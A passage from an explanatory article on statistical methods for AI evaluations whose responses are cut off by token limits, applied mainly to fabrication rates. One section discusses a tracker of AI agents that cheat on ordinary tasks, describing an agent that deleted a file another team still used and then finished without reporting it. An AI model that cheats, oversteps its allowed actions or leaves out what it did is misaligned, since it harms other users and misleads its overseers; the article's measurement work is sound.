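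| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 98.1% |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.7% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 91.6% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |

Gemma4 31B gives the most correct answers within the limit, but it drops to fifth if we count only finished responses. The four models that overtake it leave between 3% and 10% of their responses unfinished, probably on harder questions. Gemma4 31B finishes nearly everything, so its mistakes count.

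Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B answer correctly at almost the same rate (88.2% and 87.3%), but Qwen3 14B gives nearly six times as many wrong answers, and Qwen3.5 9B runs out of tokens about ten times as often. A user who can retry an unfinished response would probably prefer Qwen3.5 9B. Their error rates would be similar only if practically all of Qwen3.5 9B's unfinished responses turned out wrong and none of Qwen3 14B's did.

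If a fabrication test passes every response without a visible fabrication, a model can score better by running out of tokens. If the incorrect answers in the table were fabrications, Qwen3.5 35B would have the best score at 1.5%, and Gemma4 31B would be fifth at 2.4%. But if their unfinished responses were completed, Qwen3.5 35B's rate could be as high as 8.4%, while Gemma4 31B's could not exceed 2.7%, so the data do not show which model is better. Jiang and colleagues ran the models with thinking mode off, and more responses might have hit the token limit with it on.

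### Using the three states for honesty

Applying CRATER to honesty means relabelling the states and, for some behaviours, changing the position recorded.

| Behaviour | Replaces "correct" | Replaces "incorrect" | Replaces "unfinished" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | Ends with nothing invented | Makes its first false claim | Cut off with nothing invented so far |
| First refusal | Ends without refusing | Declines for the first time | Cut off without having refused |
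| Deception by omission | Ends having disclosed the fact | Ends without disclosing it | Cut off before the end |

Deception by omission can be coded by the response's final status, as CRATER codes a mathematics answer. Fabrication is instead timed at the first false claim, so a biography that invents an award at token 640 and hits its limit at token 1,000 counts as a fabrication at token 640. Coding it by its final status would wrongly treat it as censored.

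The description of each question would also have to change. Subject and difficulty labels helped CRATER predict mathematics results. For biographies, the amount written about the person might be a better predictor.

Jiang and colleagues say that open-ended tasks would need a clear definition of successful completion and a reliable way to assess it. Mathematics has both, since software can check whether two expressions are equivalent. A fabrication study must define a false claim and find a checker that can detect one. When the checker misses a fabrication, the response stays in the risk set and may later count as a clean ending, which makes the estimated hazard of fabrication too low and that of ending cleanly too high.

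## When being cut off is related to the behaviour

In the example of 100 biographies, the evaluator drew the length limits at random, so nothing about a scientist could affect where a response stopped. Few logs meet this condition. A response may stop early because the subject is obscure, because the prompt was long or because a safety filter flagged the text, and any of these may also affect whether the response would have gone on to include a fabrication. When one does, the censoring is informative, which biases both Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimates.

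The estimate is too low if the cut-off responses were more likely to fabricate than those still being written at the same position, and too high if they were less likely.

Some cut-offs do not bias the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes an evaluation on UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a practice network that models try to break into. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had completed 11 tests when an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The problem was unrelated to the model's behaviour, so the other runs are a fair guide to how the twelfth would have gone. Faults interrupt long runs more often, but only because there is more time for one to occur. This causes no bias because the estimators compare an interrupted run only with others that got equally far.

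### Causes and the direction of the error

Obscure subjects probably cause the most bias in tests of fabrication. A model may reason for longer about a scientist it knows little about, which leaves fewer tokens for the answer if the limit counts reasoning tokens. It is also more likely to invent something about that scientist. The limit then removes the biographies most prone to fabrication early and leaves mostly familiar subjects in the risk set, which makes the estimate of fabrication too low.

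Long prompts leave less room for the response in a shared context window, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Some prompts are long because they include source material, such as the scientist's obituary, which gives the model facts to use and makes it less likely to invent any. The responses still going at token 1,000 would then mostly answer short prompts without sources, and the estimate would be too high. Other prompts are long because they contain an earlier conversation in which the model has already invented a few things. If it elaborates on them, the estimate is too low.

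A response stuck in a repetition loop usually never produces the event, so treating it as censored makes the estimate too high. Suppose timeouts had produced the same counts as the random limits in the 100-response example, and half of the responses cut off at token 1,000 and half of those cut off at token 2,000 were in loops, ten in total. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is 32.75% if we code these ten as censored and 29.8% if we code them as clean endings. Coding loops as clean endings is reasonable if the evaluator has let a few run and found that the model rarely gets out of them.

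Safety filters, by contrast, make the standard estimate too low, and the error grows with the filter's accuracy. Suppose 100 responses reach token 500 without a fabrication and a filter stops 10 of them there, 9 of which were about to invent a drug dosage. Of the other 90, another 9 go on to invent one. The standard estimate is 9 in 90, or 10%, but without the filter the rate would be 18%. Users of the filtered product would see 9%. An evaluator should report the 9% to describe the product's safety, but needs the 18% to describe the model's own tendency to fabricate.

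A model may shorten its answer to fit the token limit if the prompt states the limit or the software tells the model how many tokens remain. Hardly any outputs are then cut off, but the limit can still distort the results. A biography shortened to 900 tokens makes fewer claims than the model would have made with more room, so the test understates how many full-length biographies contain a fabrication. The test may overstate deception by omission, because a model that is short of room may not mention that search was unavailable.

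Random limits make this problem easier to detect but do not solve it, because responses with a 3,000-token limit no longer show what the model would have written without a 1,000-token limit. If the model ignores its limit, all the groups should behave alike over the first 1,000 tokens. A higher rate of clean endings within those tokens in the 1,000-token group would suggest that the model is ending its responses early to fit the limit. The simplest precaution is not to tell the model its limit, unless the product does.

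### Why the log cannot show whether censoring is independent

No test can detect informative censoring from the recorded positions and stop reasons alone. In 1975 Anastasios Tsiatis proved that for any joint distribution of event times and censoring times, however closely the two are related, there is another in which they are independent and which produces exactly the same observed data.

The independent version is easy to construct from the share of the risk set that begins to fabricate at each position and the share that gets cut off there. A computer draws *T* and *C* separately, using those shares as the two hazards. With enough responses, the simulated log will match the real one at every position, even if every cut-off response in the real log would have begun to fabricate in its next sentence.

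Aalen–Johansen assumes that two of the ten biographies cut off at token 1,000 would have included a fabrication in the next 1,000 tokens, but all ten might have. The log would be the same in both cases, because they differ only in text that the model never wrote. A larger sample would not help, because its cut-off responses would also be missing the text after the cutoff.

Escobar-Bach and Goudet (2020), in *On the study of the Beran estimator for generalized censoring indicators*, call independence "the usual identification assumption". An identification assumption is one that the analyst needs before the data can point to a single answer. Here it is

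Pr(*T* > *t* and *C* > *t*) = Pr(*T* > *t*) × Pr(*C* > *t*).

The left side is the share of responses that by position *t* have neither had the event nor been cut off, which the evaluator can count. The survival function is one of the two factors on the right, and without the independence assumption there is no unique way to separate them. Escobar-Bach and Goudet use a weaker form of the assumption, which requires independence only among cases with the same recorded features.

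That weaker form of independence is often the best an evaluator can hope for. An evaluator can't prove from a log that censoring is independent, but can see from it whether cut-offs are more common for some kinds of prompt than for others. If those kinds of prompt also differ in how often the model fabricates, the pooled estimate is wrong, and the evaluator can take steps to correct it.

### Correcting for a recorded cause

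Suppose an evaluator asks for biographies of 100 obscure and 100 familiar scientists. The token limit includes reasoning, and the model reasons longer about obscure people, so 80 of the responses about them are cut off before the answer begins, compared with 20 of those about familiar people. Each of the remaining 100 responses either contains a fabrication or ends naturally.

| Subjects | Responses | Cut off | Completed | Completed with a fabrication |
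| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure | 100 | 80 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Familiar | 100 | 20 | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The pooled estimate is 20%. The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the same figure because every cut-off comes before any fabrication, which leaves the 100 completed responses as the risk set. But 80 of those responses are about familiar scientists, who make up only half of the test.

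Stratification estimates the rate separately in each group and then averages the groups according to their shares of the whole test:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

Wolfson, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2014), in *A Naive Bayes machine learning approach to risk prediction*, describe the same remedy for predicting heart disease from health insurers' records, with a Kaplan–Meier curve for each group. They did not use it because they thought censoring in their data might well be random. Patients often left the insurance plan because their employer switched plans, which has little to do with their risk of heart disease. That argument is harder to make for a model that runs out of tokens on difficult subjects.

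Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting reaches 35% by a different route. Each completed response counts as one divided by the chance that a response of its kind is completed. For obscure subjects that chance is 20/100, so each completed response gets a weight of 5 and represents itself and four cut-off ones. For familiar subjects it is 80/100 and the weight is 1.25. The weighted number of fabrications is

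12 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 70,

and 70 out of 200 is 35%.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The standard error of the 35% is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if all 200 responses had been completed. The pooled 20% has a standard error of only 4 points, so it looks more reliable than the 35%, even though the 35% is the better estimate.

The ordinary estimators already use weights of this kind. Bladt and Furrer show that the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share with an event by position *t* is equal to

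(1/*n*) × the sum of 1/*K*(*t*ᵢ) over cases with an event by *t*,

where *n* is the number of cases, *t*ᵢ is the position of each event and *K*(*t*ᵢ) is the estimated chance of not being censored before it. The same formula works for Aalen–Johansen. Tichy describes an intuitive way to get the weights, which Efron proposed in 1967. Every response starts with a weight of 1, and whenever one is cut off, the responses still being written share its weight equally.

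In the 100-response example, the ten responses cut off at token 1,000 leave a total weight of 10 to the 60 still going, which now count 1.17 each. The ten cut off at token 2,000 leave 11.67 to the remaining 20, which then count 1.75 each. The fabrications therefore add up to

10 × 1 + 12 × 1.17 + 5 × 1.75 = 32.75.

Efron's method shows why the pooled estimate is biased. When a response about an obscure scientist is cut off, the method redistributes its weight among the responses still in the risk set, most of which are about familiar scientists. Stratifying or weighting by group redistributes that weight only to other responses about obscure scientists.

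The two corrections always agree when there is a single feature with a few categories. With several features, the groups soon become too small for stratification, so the evaluator can instead fit a regression that predicts the chance of being cut off at each position. Weighting can also use features that change during the response, such as the number of hedges so far or how much of the budget the model has used. If the evaluator computes a confidence interval by resampling prompts, each resample needs its own weights, since the weights are estimates too.

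### When weighting fails

Weighting assumes that the evaluator has recorded every feature that affects both whether a response is cut off and whether it contains fabrications, so that among responses with the same recorded features, the cut-off ones are no more likely to contain fabrications than the rest. This is doubtful even in the example. The 20 completed responses about obscure scientists may be the ones that needed the least reasoning, perhaps because the model knew a little more about those people. If 80% of the 80 cut-off responses would have contained fabrications, instead of 60%, the true overall rate is 43%. A finer measure of obscurity, such as how much has been written about each person, might reveal part of this difference.

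The other requirement is that some responses of every kind are completed. Suppose that 99 of the 100 responses about obscure scientists were cut off. The single completed one would have a weight of 100. The overall estimate would be 55% if that response contained a fabrication and 5% if it did not.

Extreme weights are therefore a warning. A useful measure of their effect is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 64 in the original example, so the 100 completed responses contain about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. With the single weight of 100, it falls to about 4, even though 81 responses were completed. Capping large weights at, say, 10 makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias the weights are meant to remove.

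If all 100 responses about obscure scientists were cut off, no weight would look extreme. The 80 completed responses about familiar scientists would each have a weight of 1.25, and the estimate would be a plausible 10%. But the weights would add up to only 100, even though the test had 200 responses. Comparing this total with the number of responses is easy and catches the worst failures.

Recording a filter's score at each position and weighting by it often can't correct for the responses the filter cuts off. If the filter stops every response that scores above 0.9, for example, no response continues past that score, so the evaluator has no data on what the stopped responses would have said. The evaluator can either test without the filter or restrict the conclusion to text that the filter allows.

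### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who cannot defend either assumption can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. Suppose again that timeouts produced the counts in the 100-response table. By token 3,000, 27 responses contain a fabrication. Another 20 were cut off before then, 10 at token 1,000 and 10 at token 2,000. The rate is 27% if none of these 20 would have contained a fabrication by token 3,000, and 47% if all of them would have.

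The ten responses cut off at token 3,000 do not affect this range, because the evaluator saw all their text up to that point, but they leave the eventual rate uncertain, between 27% and 57%.

These bounds hold regardless of why the responses stopped. The width of the range is the share of responses cut off too early to show whether the behaviour occurred. In the test of obscure and familiar scientists, where half the responses were cut off, the rate could be from 10% to 60%. Collecting more responses does not narrow this range; it reduces only the sampling error, which widens the range further. With ordinary 95% margins on each end, the range of 27% to 47% becomes about 18% to 57%.

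Modest assumptions can narrow the range considerably. If the evaluator is confident that the cut-off responses were at least as likely to end in a fabrication as those still running, the Aalen–Johansen estimate becomes the lower bound and the range is 32.75% to 47%. This assumption might hold when timeouts mostly affect difficult subjects. If 10 of the 20 early cut-offs were loops that would never have ended in a fabrication, the upper bound falls to 37%.

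An evaluator should publish the bounds whenever many responses are cut off. If a decision would be the same at both ends of the range, there is no need to argue about censoring. But the ends are rarely believable. For example, it would be strange if every biography that timed out would have gone wrong when fewer than half of the completed ones did.

### Varying the assumption

A sensitivity analysis tries values within the range and shows how different the cut-off responses would have to be for the conclusion to change. It naturally starts from the 5.75 fabrications that the Aalen–Johansen estimate attributes to the 20 early cut-offs. This means a 32.5% chance of fabrication for each response cut off at token 1,000 and a 25% chance for each one cut off at token 2,000.

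We can multiply the 5.75 by the ratio of the cut-off responses' fabrication rate to the rate the standard estimate assumes.

| Multiplier | Fabrications among the 20 early cut-offs | Rate by token 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 5.75 | 32.75% |
| 2 | 11.5 | 38.5% |
| 3.48 | 20 | 47% |

A multiplier of 1 means independent censoring. The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds. However, a multiplier much above 3 can hold only as an average, because tripling a 32.5% chance already gives 97.5%.

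The most useful number is often the multiplier at which a decision would change. If a company will release a model only when its fabrication rate is below 35%, 8 fabrications among the cut-off responses would block the release, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.4. To release the model, the company would have to believe that responses that timed out were less than 40% more likely to contain fabrications than the rest. Most people who have looked at such responses would probably not rely on that assumption.

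Recorded features can suggest which multipliers are realistic. In the test of obscure and familiar scientists, the pooled estimate is 20 fabrications among the 100 cut-off responses. The stratified estimate is 50, with 48 from the obscure group and 2 from the familiar one. Accounting for this one feature gives a multiplier of 2.5, so a sensitivity analysis that stopped at 2 would have missed the better estimate. After correcting for all recorded features, the evaluator can use a narrower range of multipliers to allow for unrecorded ones.

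Copula models formalise this exercise. A copula is a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence. Suppose that at some position 60% of responses would still be free of the event if nothing cut them off, and 60% would not yet have been cut off if nothing else had ended them. If the two are independent, 36% of responses are still under observation. The share is 60% if early events and early cut-offs always fall in the same responses, and 20% if they never do. The analyst picks a degree of dependence, finds the curve for *T* that fits the observed data, then repeats this for other degrees of dependence.

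Tsiatis's result means that the degree of dependence can't be determined from the data, so a copula model still requires judgement. It gives a whole curve instead of a single rate, and it keeps every probability between 0 and 1. However, the multiplier is easier to discuss, because people who have read the responses can have an opinion on whether the cut-off ones were twice as likely to go wrong, but few could say whether the dependence was closer to 0.3 or 0.5.

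### Testing a published ranking

We can use the same arithmetic to test a ranking when the underlying runs are unavailable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

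Cheating can come late in a run. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If a limit had stopped the run before the deletion, the run would have looked clean. The tracker's front page does not give any limit on the runs, the number of runs that reached one, or Gray Swan's method for scoring unfinished runs.

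Suppose some of Astra's runs hit a limit before any cheating and were counted as clean, while all of Fable's runs finished. If *c* is the share of Astra's runs that were cut off this way and *q* is the chance that such a run would have gone on to cheat, Astra's rate would have been 0.8% + *c* × *q* if every run had finished. That is higher than Fable's rate when *c* × *q* is more than 3.3 percentage points.

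| Chance that a cut-off run would have cheated | Share of Astra's runs needed to reach 4.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 4.1% | 80% |

In the last row, the cut-off runs are no different from the others. A limit stops 80% of the runs before any cheating, and the remaining 20% cheat at a rate of 4.1%. So if cut-offs were unrelated to cheating, the ranking would be wrong only if almost all of Astra's runs were incomplete, which is hard to believe. If cut-offs were strongly related to cheating, one incomplete run in 30 would be enough to make the ranking wrong.

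If the same limit applied to both models, some of Fable's runs were presumably cut off too, which makes a reversal less likely. If both models have the same share of cut-off runs, and those runs are equally likely to end in cheating, both cheating rates rise by the same amount and their order doesn't change. The order can reverse only if Astra's runs are cut off more often than Fable's, or if its cut-off runs are more likely to end in cheating.

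Averaging over scenarios makes a reversal easier to imagine. Each of the 25 scenarios counts for 4% of the score, so one long scenario could account for all of the missing 3.3 points if a limit stopped at least 83% of Astra's runs in it just before they cheated. A low share of cut-off runs in every scenario would therefore be more reassuring than a low overall share.

The scores also have sampling error. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% score as Fable. If Fable's interval is similar, its true rate could be as low as 1.2%, and cut-offs in 0.4% of Astra's runs could then reverse the order.

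Some other comparisons on the tracker are much more secure than this one, and some are much less secure. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Even if every cut-off run would have ended in cheating, a limit would have to have stopped half of Astra's runs for Astra to match that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, only 0.3 points more than Astra. On the same assumption, one hidden cut-off in every 330 of Astra's runs would be enough to close that gap.

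## Choosing length limits and continuing cut-off responses

An evaluator can often obtain the missing text instead of guessing at it in a sensitivity analysis. A language model chooses each token using only the text so far, so an evaluator who saved the prompt and partial response can return them to the model and let it continue.

### Resuming from the saved text

A resumed response is as good as one that never stopped, provided nothing that affects the next token has changed. Resuming requires the same weights, the same sampling settings, such as temperature, and all the preceding text, including the system prompt, any tool results, the hidden reasoning and the partial answer. The random seed can differ, because the new tokens still come from the same distribution. Saving the tokens themselves is safest, since a limit can fall in the middle of a word and retokenizing the saved text may split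 that word differently.

For models with downloadable weights, Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documents a setting, `continue_final_message`, that removes the end-of-sequence token from the last message so that the model continues it. If the output was cut off during the reasoning, the evaluator has to resume the reasoning field, because text placed in the answer field closes the reasoning block and the model would then answer before its reasoning was complete.

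Some providers reject requests that end with the model's own text. In a Databricks forum post, *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reports that a request for Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error stating that the conversation "must end with a user message". Agno's *Append Trailing User Message* describes a workaround in a framework for building agents. When a conversation ends with the model's own text, the framework adds a user turn containing the word "continue". This happens automatically for Claude 4.6 and later.

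Asking the model to continue is a reasonable way to get the rest of a biography, but it is a different experiment. The model is now responding to a user who has read the first part and wants more, so it might correct an earlier mistake, start again or add material that it would otherwise have left out. A response that was one sentence from its natural end may gain three paragraphs, each with new claims that could be false. The result describes a product with a "continue" button, and an evaluator should check that the evaluation framework doesn't send continuation requests without being told to.

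Replacing only the cut-off responses with new ones sampled at a higher limit is also wrong. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a short, clean biography half the time and a long one that ends in a fabrication the other half. Out of 100 responses, the limit cuts off the 50 long ones before the fabrication. If the evaluator replaces those with 50 new responses, about 25 will be short and clean, so the estimated fabrication rate will be 25% instead of 50%. The evaluator should rerun all 100 at the higher limit or, for each cut-off response, keep resampling the prompt until a new response reaches the old limit without a fabrication, then score that complete response instead.

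### Following up a random sample

Continuing every cut-off response may be too expensive, especially if people have to check the new claims by hand. A random sample is enough. Suppose the evaluator picks 10 of the 30 cut-off responses in the 100-response example at random, continues them to their natural end and finds fabrications in 6. Each of the ten represents three cut-off responses, so the estimated eventual rate is

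(27 + 30 × 6/10) / 100 = 45%.

If the evaluator had continued all 30 responses, the standard error would be about 5.0 percentage points. Continuing only 10 adds a separate error of about 4.0 points, for a combined standard error of √(5.0² + 4.0²), or 6.4 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 32% to 58%. This is still wide, but without the follow-up, the worst-case bounds with the same allowance for sampling error would run from 18% to 67%. Continuing 20 responses would lower the standard error to about 5.3 points, so continuing the last ten would reduce it only slightly more.

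Adding the 6 new fabrications to the original 27 and reporting 33% would be a mistake, because it counts the 20 responses nobody continued as free of fabrication. The same mistake can make a medical study greatly underestimate mortality. Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues (2008), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, studied an HIV programme in western Kenya in which 3,624 of 8,977 patients had dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of them and found out whether 621 of those were alive or dead. Recorded deaths alone gave a one-year mortality of 1.7%. Adding the deaths the workers found raised it to 2.8%. Using the traced patients to represent the untraced ones as well gave an estimate of 9.2% or 9.9%, depending on the method.

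One of those methods, from Frangakis and Rubin (2001), estimates survival from such a follow-up, known as double sampling. It averages the hazards of dropouts and other patients, weighted by the sizes of the two groups. A weakness of the Kenyan estimates is that the workers found only 54% of the people they looked for, and those they missed may have been more likely to have died. An evaluator can continue nearly any saved response, but one stuck in a loop will never end. The follow-up therefore needs its own generous length limit, and a response that reaches that limit is censored again.

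The evaluator has to randomly choose which responses to continue, because the ones that look suspicious cannot represent the rest. Suspicious responses can have a higher chance of selection, as long as that chance is known. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, a study of HIV patients in Uganda, describes weighting each traced patient by the inverse of the proportion traced. Similarly, an evaluator could continue all 6 responses that mention an award, with a weight of 1, and a random 6 of the other 24, with a weight of 4.

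Continuing cut-off responses also lets the evaluator test the assumption of independent censoring, which can't be tested from the original log alone. The Aalen–Johansen estimate implies that 5.75 of the 20 responses cut off at tokens 1,000 and 2,000 would have contained a fabrication by token 3,000. If the evaluator continued all 20 to token 3,000 and found fabrications in 12, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the evaluator should look for a cause of the cut-offs that also affects fabrication.

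### Assigning limits at random

An evaluator who cannot resume responses can vary the limits from the start. Suppose a random draw gives 50 of 100 responses a limit of 2,000 tokens, 30 a limit of 4,000 and 20 a limit of 16,000. At worst, the test uses

50 × 2,000 + 30 × 4,000 + 20 × 16,000 = 540,000 tokens,

compared with 1.6 million if every response had the longest limit. As in the 100-response example, the random draw makes censoring independent, provided the model does not know its limit.

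The saving makes estimates less precise at long lengths. Suppose 10% of responses begin to fabricate in the first 2,000 tokens, another 10% by token 4,000 and another 10% by token 16,000. In the same stretches, 30%, 20% and 20% of responses end without fabricating.

| By token | True fabrication rate | In the risk set at the start of the stretch, random limits | Standard error, random limits | Standard error, all at 16,000 |
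| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 10% | 100 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 4,000 | 20% | 30 | 4.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 16,000 | 30% | 6 | 7.4 points | 4.6 points |

Everything the evaluator learns about the last 12,000 tokens comes from about six responses.

Random limits also save fewer tokens in practice than in the worst case, because most responses end long before token 16,000. If responses that fabricate or end cleanly in a stretch finish halfway through it on average, the random limits use about 241,000 tokens and the uniform limit uses 430,000. For 241,000 tokens, the evaluator could instead run 56 responses that all have the longest limit. The standard error would be lower than with random limits at token 16,000 (6.1 points) but not at token 2,000 (4.0 points). Random limits are therefore a good choice for studying the early part of the curve, or when worst-case token use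 matters. For estimating the eventual rate, running fewer responses to the end is better.

If cut-off responses can be resumed, the evaluator can carry out the same design in stages. The evaluator runs every response to token 2,000, continues a random half of the unfinished ones to 4,000, then a random 40% of those still unfinished to 16,000. This gives the same data on average, and the evaluator can see how many responses remain before deciding how many to continue.

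Davidov and colleagues found that how limits vary matters a lot when the budget is small. They wanted a lower bound on the number of samples before the first unsafe response that would hold for 90% of prompts. In a simple design, they drew each prompt's limit at random, independently of the prompt. Few prompts got enough samples to be informative, those few had very large weights, and the bounds often failed at small budgets. In the better design, they predicted how many samples each prompt needed, then gave it either that number or none, with a known probability. The resulting bounds held for close to 90% of prompts in a test on sentences chosen to measure toxicity. For biographies, this suggests giving long limits more often to the subjects likely to need them, and weighting accordingly.

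### Setting a limit from a pilot

Most studies use a single limit for every response, and a pilot can help choose it. The evaluator generates perhaps 200 responses with the highest practical limit and estimates a Kaplan–Meier curve, with the natural end of a response as the event. The evaluator can ignore fabrications at this stage because responses continue to use tokens after them. The height of the curve at a given limit is the share of responses that would be unfinished at that limit, and the restricted mean up to that limit is the expected number of tokens per response.

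Here is an invented pilot, with straight lines between the points used to calculate the area.

| Limit | Unfinished | Expected tokens per response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 60% | 800 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 1,250 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 1,650 |
| 8,000 | 4% | 1,930 |
| 16,000 | 3% | 2,210 |

Raising the limit from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens increases the expected cost by only 32% and cuts the share of unfinished responses from 30% to 10%. Raising it from 8,000 to 16,000 adds another 15% to the expected cost and lets one more response in a hundred finish.

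The share of responses left unfinished equals the width of the worst-case range for the fabrication rate, so a limit that leaves 10% unfinished is too low for a study that needs to distinguish a 5% rate from an 8% rate. Setting the limit at 8,000 tokens and following up a sample of the 4% left unfinished would probably be a better use of money than raising the limit to 16,000. The evaluator should choose the limit before looking at any fabrication results, and should base it on the wordiest model and the kind of prompt that draws the longest answers.

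Anthropic's *Task budgets* similarly recommends measuring agents' token use on representative tasks and starting from the 99th percentile. A pilot of 200 responses is rather small for estimating that percentile, since only two responses lie above it. We cannot estimate it at all from the invented pilot, because 3% of responses are still unfinished at the highest limit.

A pilot with a low token limit can give misleading results about response length. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) tested an edit intended to shorten models' reasoning, generating new answers to every question at each of five limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. At the lowest limit, between 78% and 100% of the unedited models' responses were unfinished, so the mean reasoning length mostly reflected the limit, and no strength of the edit changed it by more than 2.4%. The edit's reductions in length appeared only at higher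 limits.

At the other extreme, a limit that no response reaches has no effect. *TimeStampEval* (2025) varied Gemini Flash 2.5's reasoning allowance, but the model typically used 600 to 850 tokens, and larger allowances made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

Before raising a high limit again, it helps to read the responses that are still unfinished. The audit in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* flagged one combination of model and test where cut-offs might have mattered. The cut-offs happened because Qwen3-30B-A3B got stuck in a loop of producing stacked accent marks in response to adversarial prompts, so a higher limit would only have produced more of them.

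### Checking that the limit leaves earlier text unchanged

If the limit only stops the text, one long run provides the results for every shorter limit. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) did this by scoring the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of the same responses. On one task, 248 of 348 responses from a Gemma 4 model hit the 40-token limit and 60 hit the 256-token limit, but 84 were correct at each length.

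This shortcut fails if the model is told its budget. Anthropic's task budgets give the model a running countdown so it can adjust its output to fit, whereas `max_tokens` only cuts the text off. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also receive automatic updates on how much of their context window is left. Other Claude models do not, unless the developer sets a task budget.

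Cutting off a model's responses can have very different effects from training it to be brief. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 62.4% accuracy with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 93.3% of its responses and reduced accuracy to 31.9%. Versions trained to reason in about 2,000 tokens scored 61.0% and 62.3%. We would learn almost nothing about the trained versions by truncating the original model's long responses.

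To check for pacing, the evaluator can run the same prompts with two length limits and compare the responses up to the lower limit. Suppose 500 responses have a limit of 1,000 tokens and 500 have a limit of 4,000. If 48% of the first group and 40% of the second end naturally within 1,000 tokens, the difference is more than twice its standard error, and the model is probably shortening its answers under the lower limit. The evaluator should also compare the number of claims in the first 1,000 tokens, since a model could fit in more claims without ending sooner.

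The comparison needs a control, because two runs with identical settings also differ. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised a limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which reduced the share of cut-off responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. The study used the results to sort problems by difficulty. The sets from the two limits had an overlap of 0.90, where 1 means identical, while two runs at the same limit had an overlap of 0.88. So the higher limit changed the set no more than repeating the test did.

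### Experiments that vary the token budget

*Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that had to share information to defuse a simulated bomb. It ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through the same 216 episodes at three thinking settings and kept everything else fixed. The success rate was 20.4% with thinking turned off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with thinking uncapped.

The first of those increases shows why an evaluator should count errors and unfinished runs separately. With capped thinking, 34 fewer teams ran out of time than with no thinking, while 22 more succeeded and 12 more ended in a wrong action (109, up from 97). Wrong actions therefore rose from 45% to 50% of all episodes but fell from 69% to 62% of those that did not time out. If the wrong actions had been fabrications, the larger budget would have looked harmful by the first measure and helpful by the second.

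*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) is a cleaner test of a hard limit. Models had to list the medical terms in clinical sentences, and their answers were scored from 0 to 1 at five limits. Scores were between 0.68 and 0.72 at 512 tokens and between 0.83 and 0.90 at 2,048. The models found more of the terms as the limit rose, but the share of their answers that were right changed relatively little. At 900 tokens, each model hit the limit on 79 to 87 sentences, which contained about half of all the terms. A fabrication test could easily show the same pattern, with the share of claims that are false staying stable while the number of false claims keeps growing, mostly in the longest responses.

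Results from ability tests are hard to apply to fabrication tests, because a low length limit lowers ability scores but can raise fabrication-test scores. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 99.0% of responses that finished within 512 tokens were correct, compared with 31.8% of those cut off.

Studies of hallucination more often vary reasoning effort, a setting that tells the model how much to think. *HalluWorld* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% across all settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% without thinking and 7.7% to 8.1% with it. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to between 24.0% and 27.1%.

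Effort can change whether a model answers at all, so these results do not predict the effect of a hard limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined the questions on which gpt-oss-20b hallucinated only at higher effort. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model had declined to attempt 95.0% of these questions at lower effort. With Grok-3 mini, by contrast, 93.1% of the hallucinations that disappeared at higher effort did so because the model no longer attempted the question.

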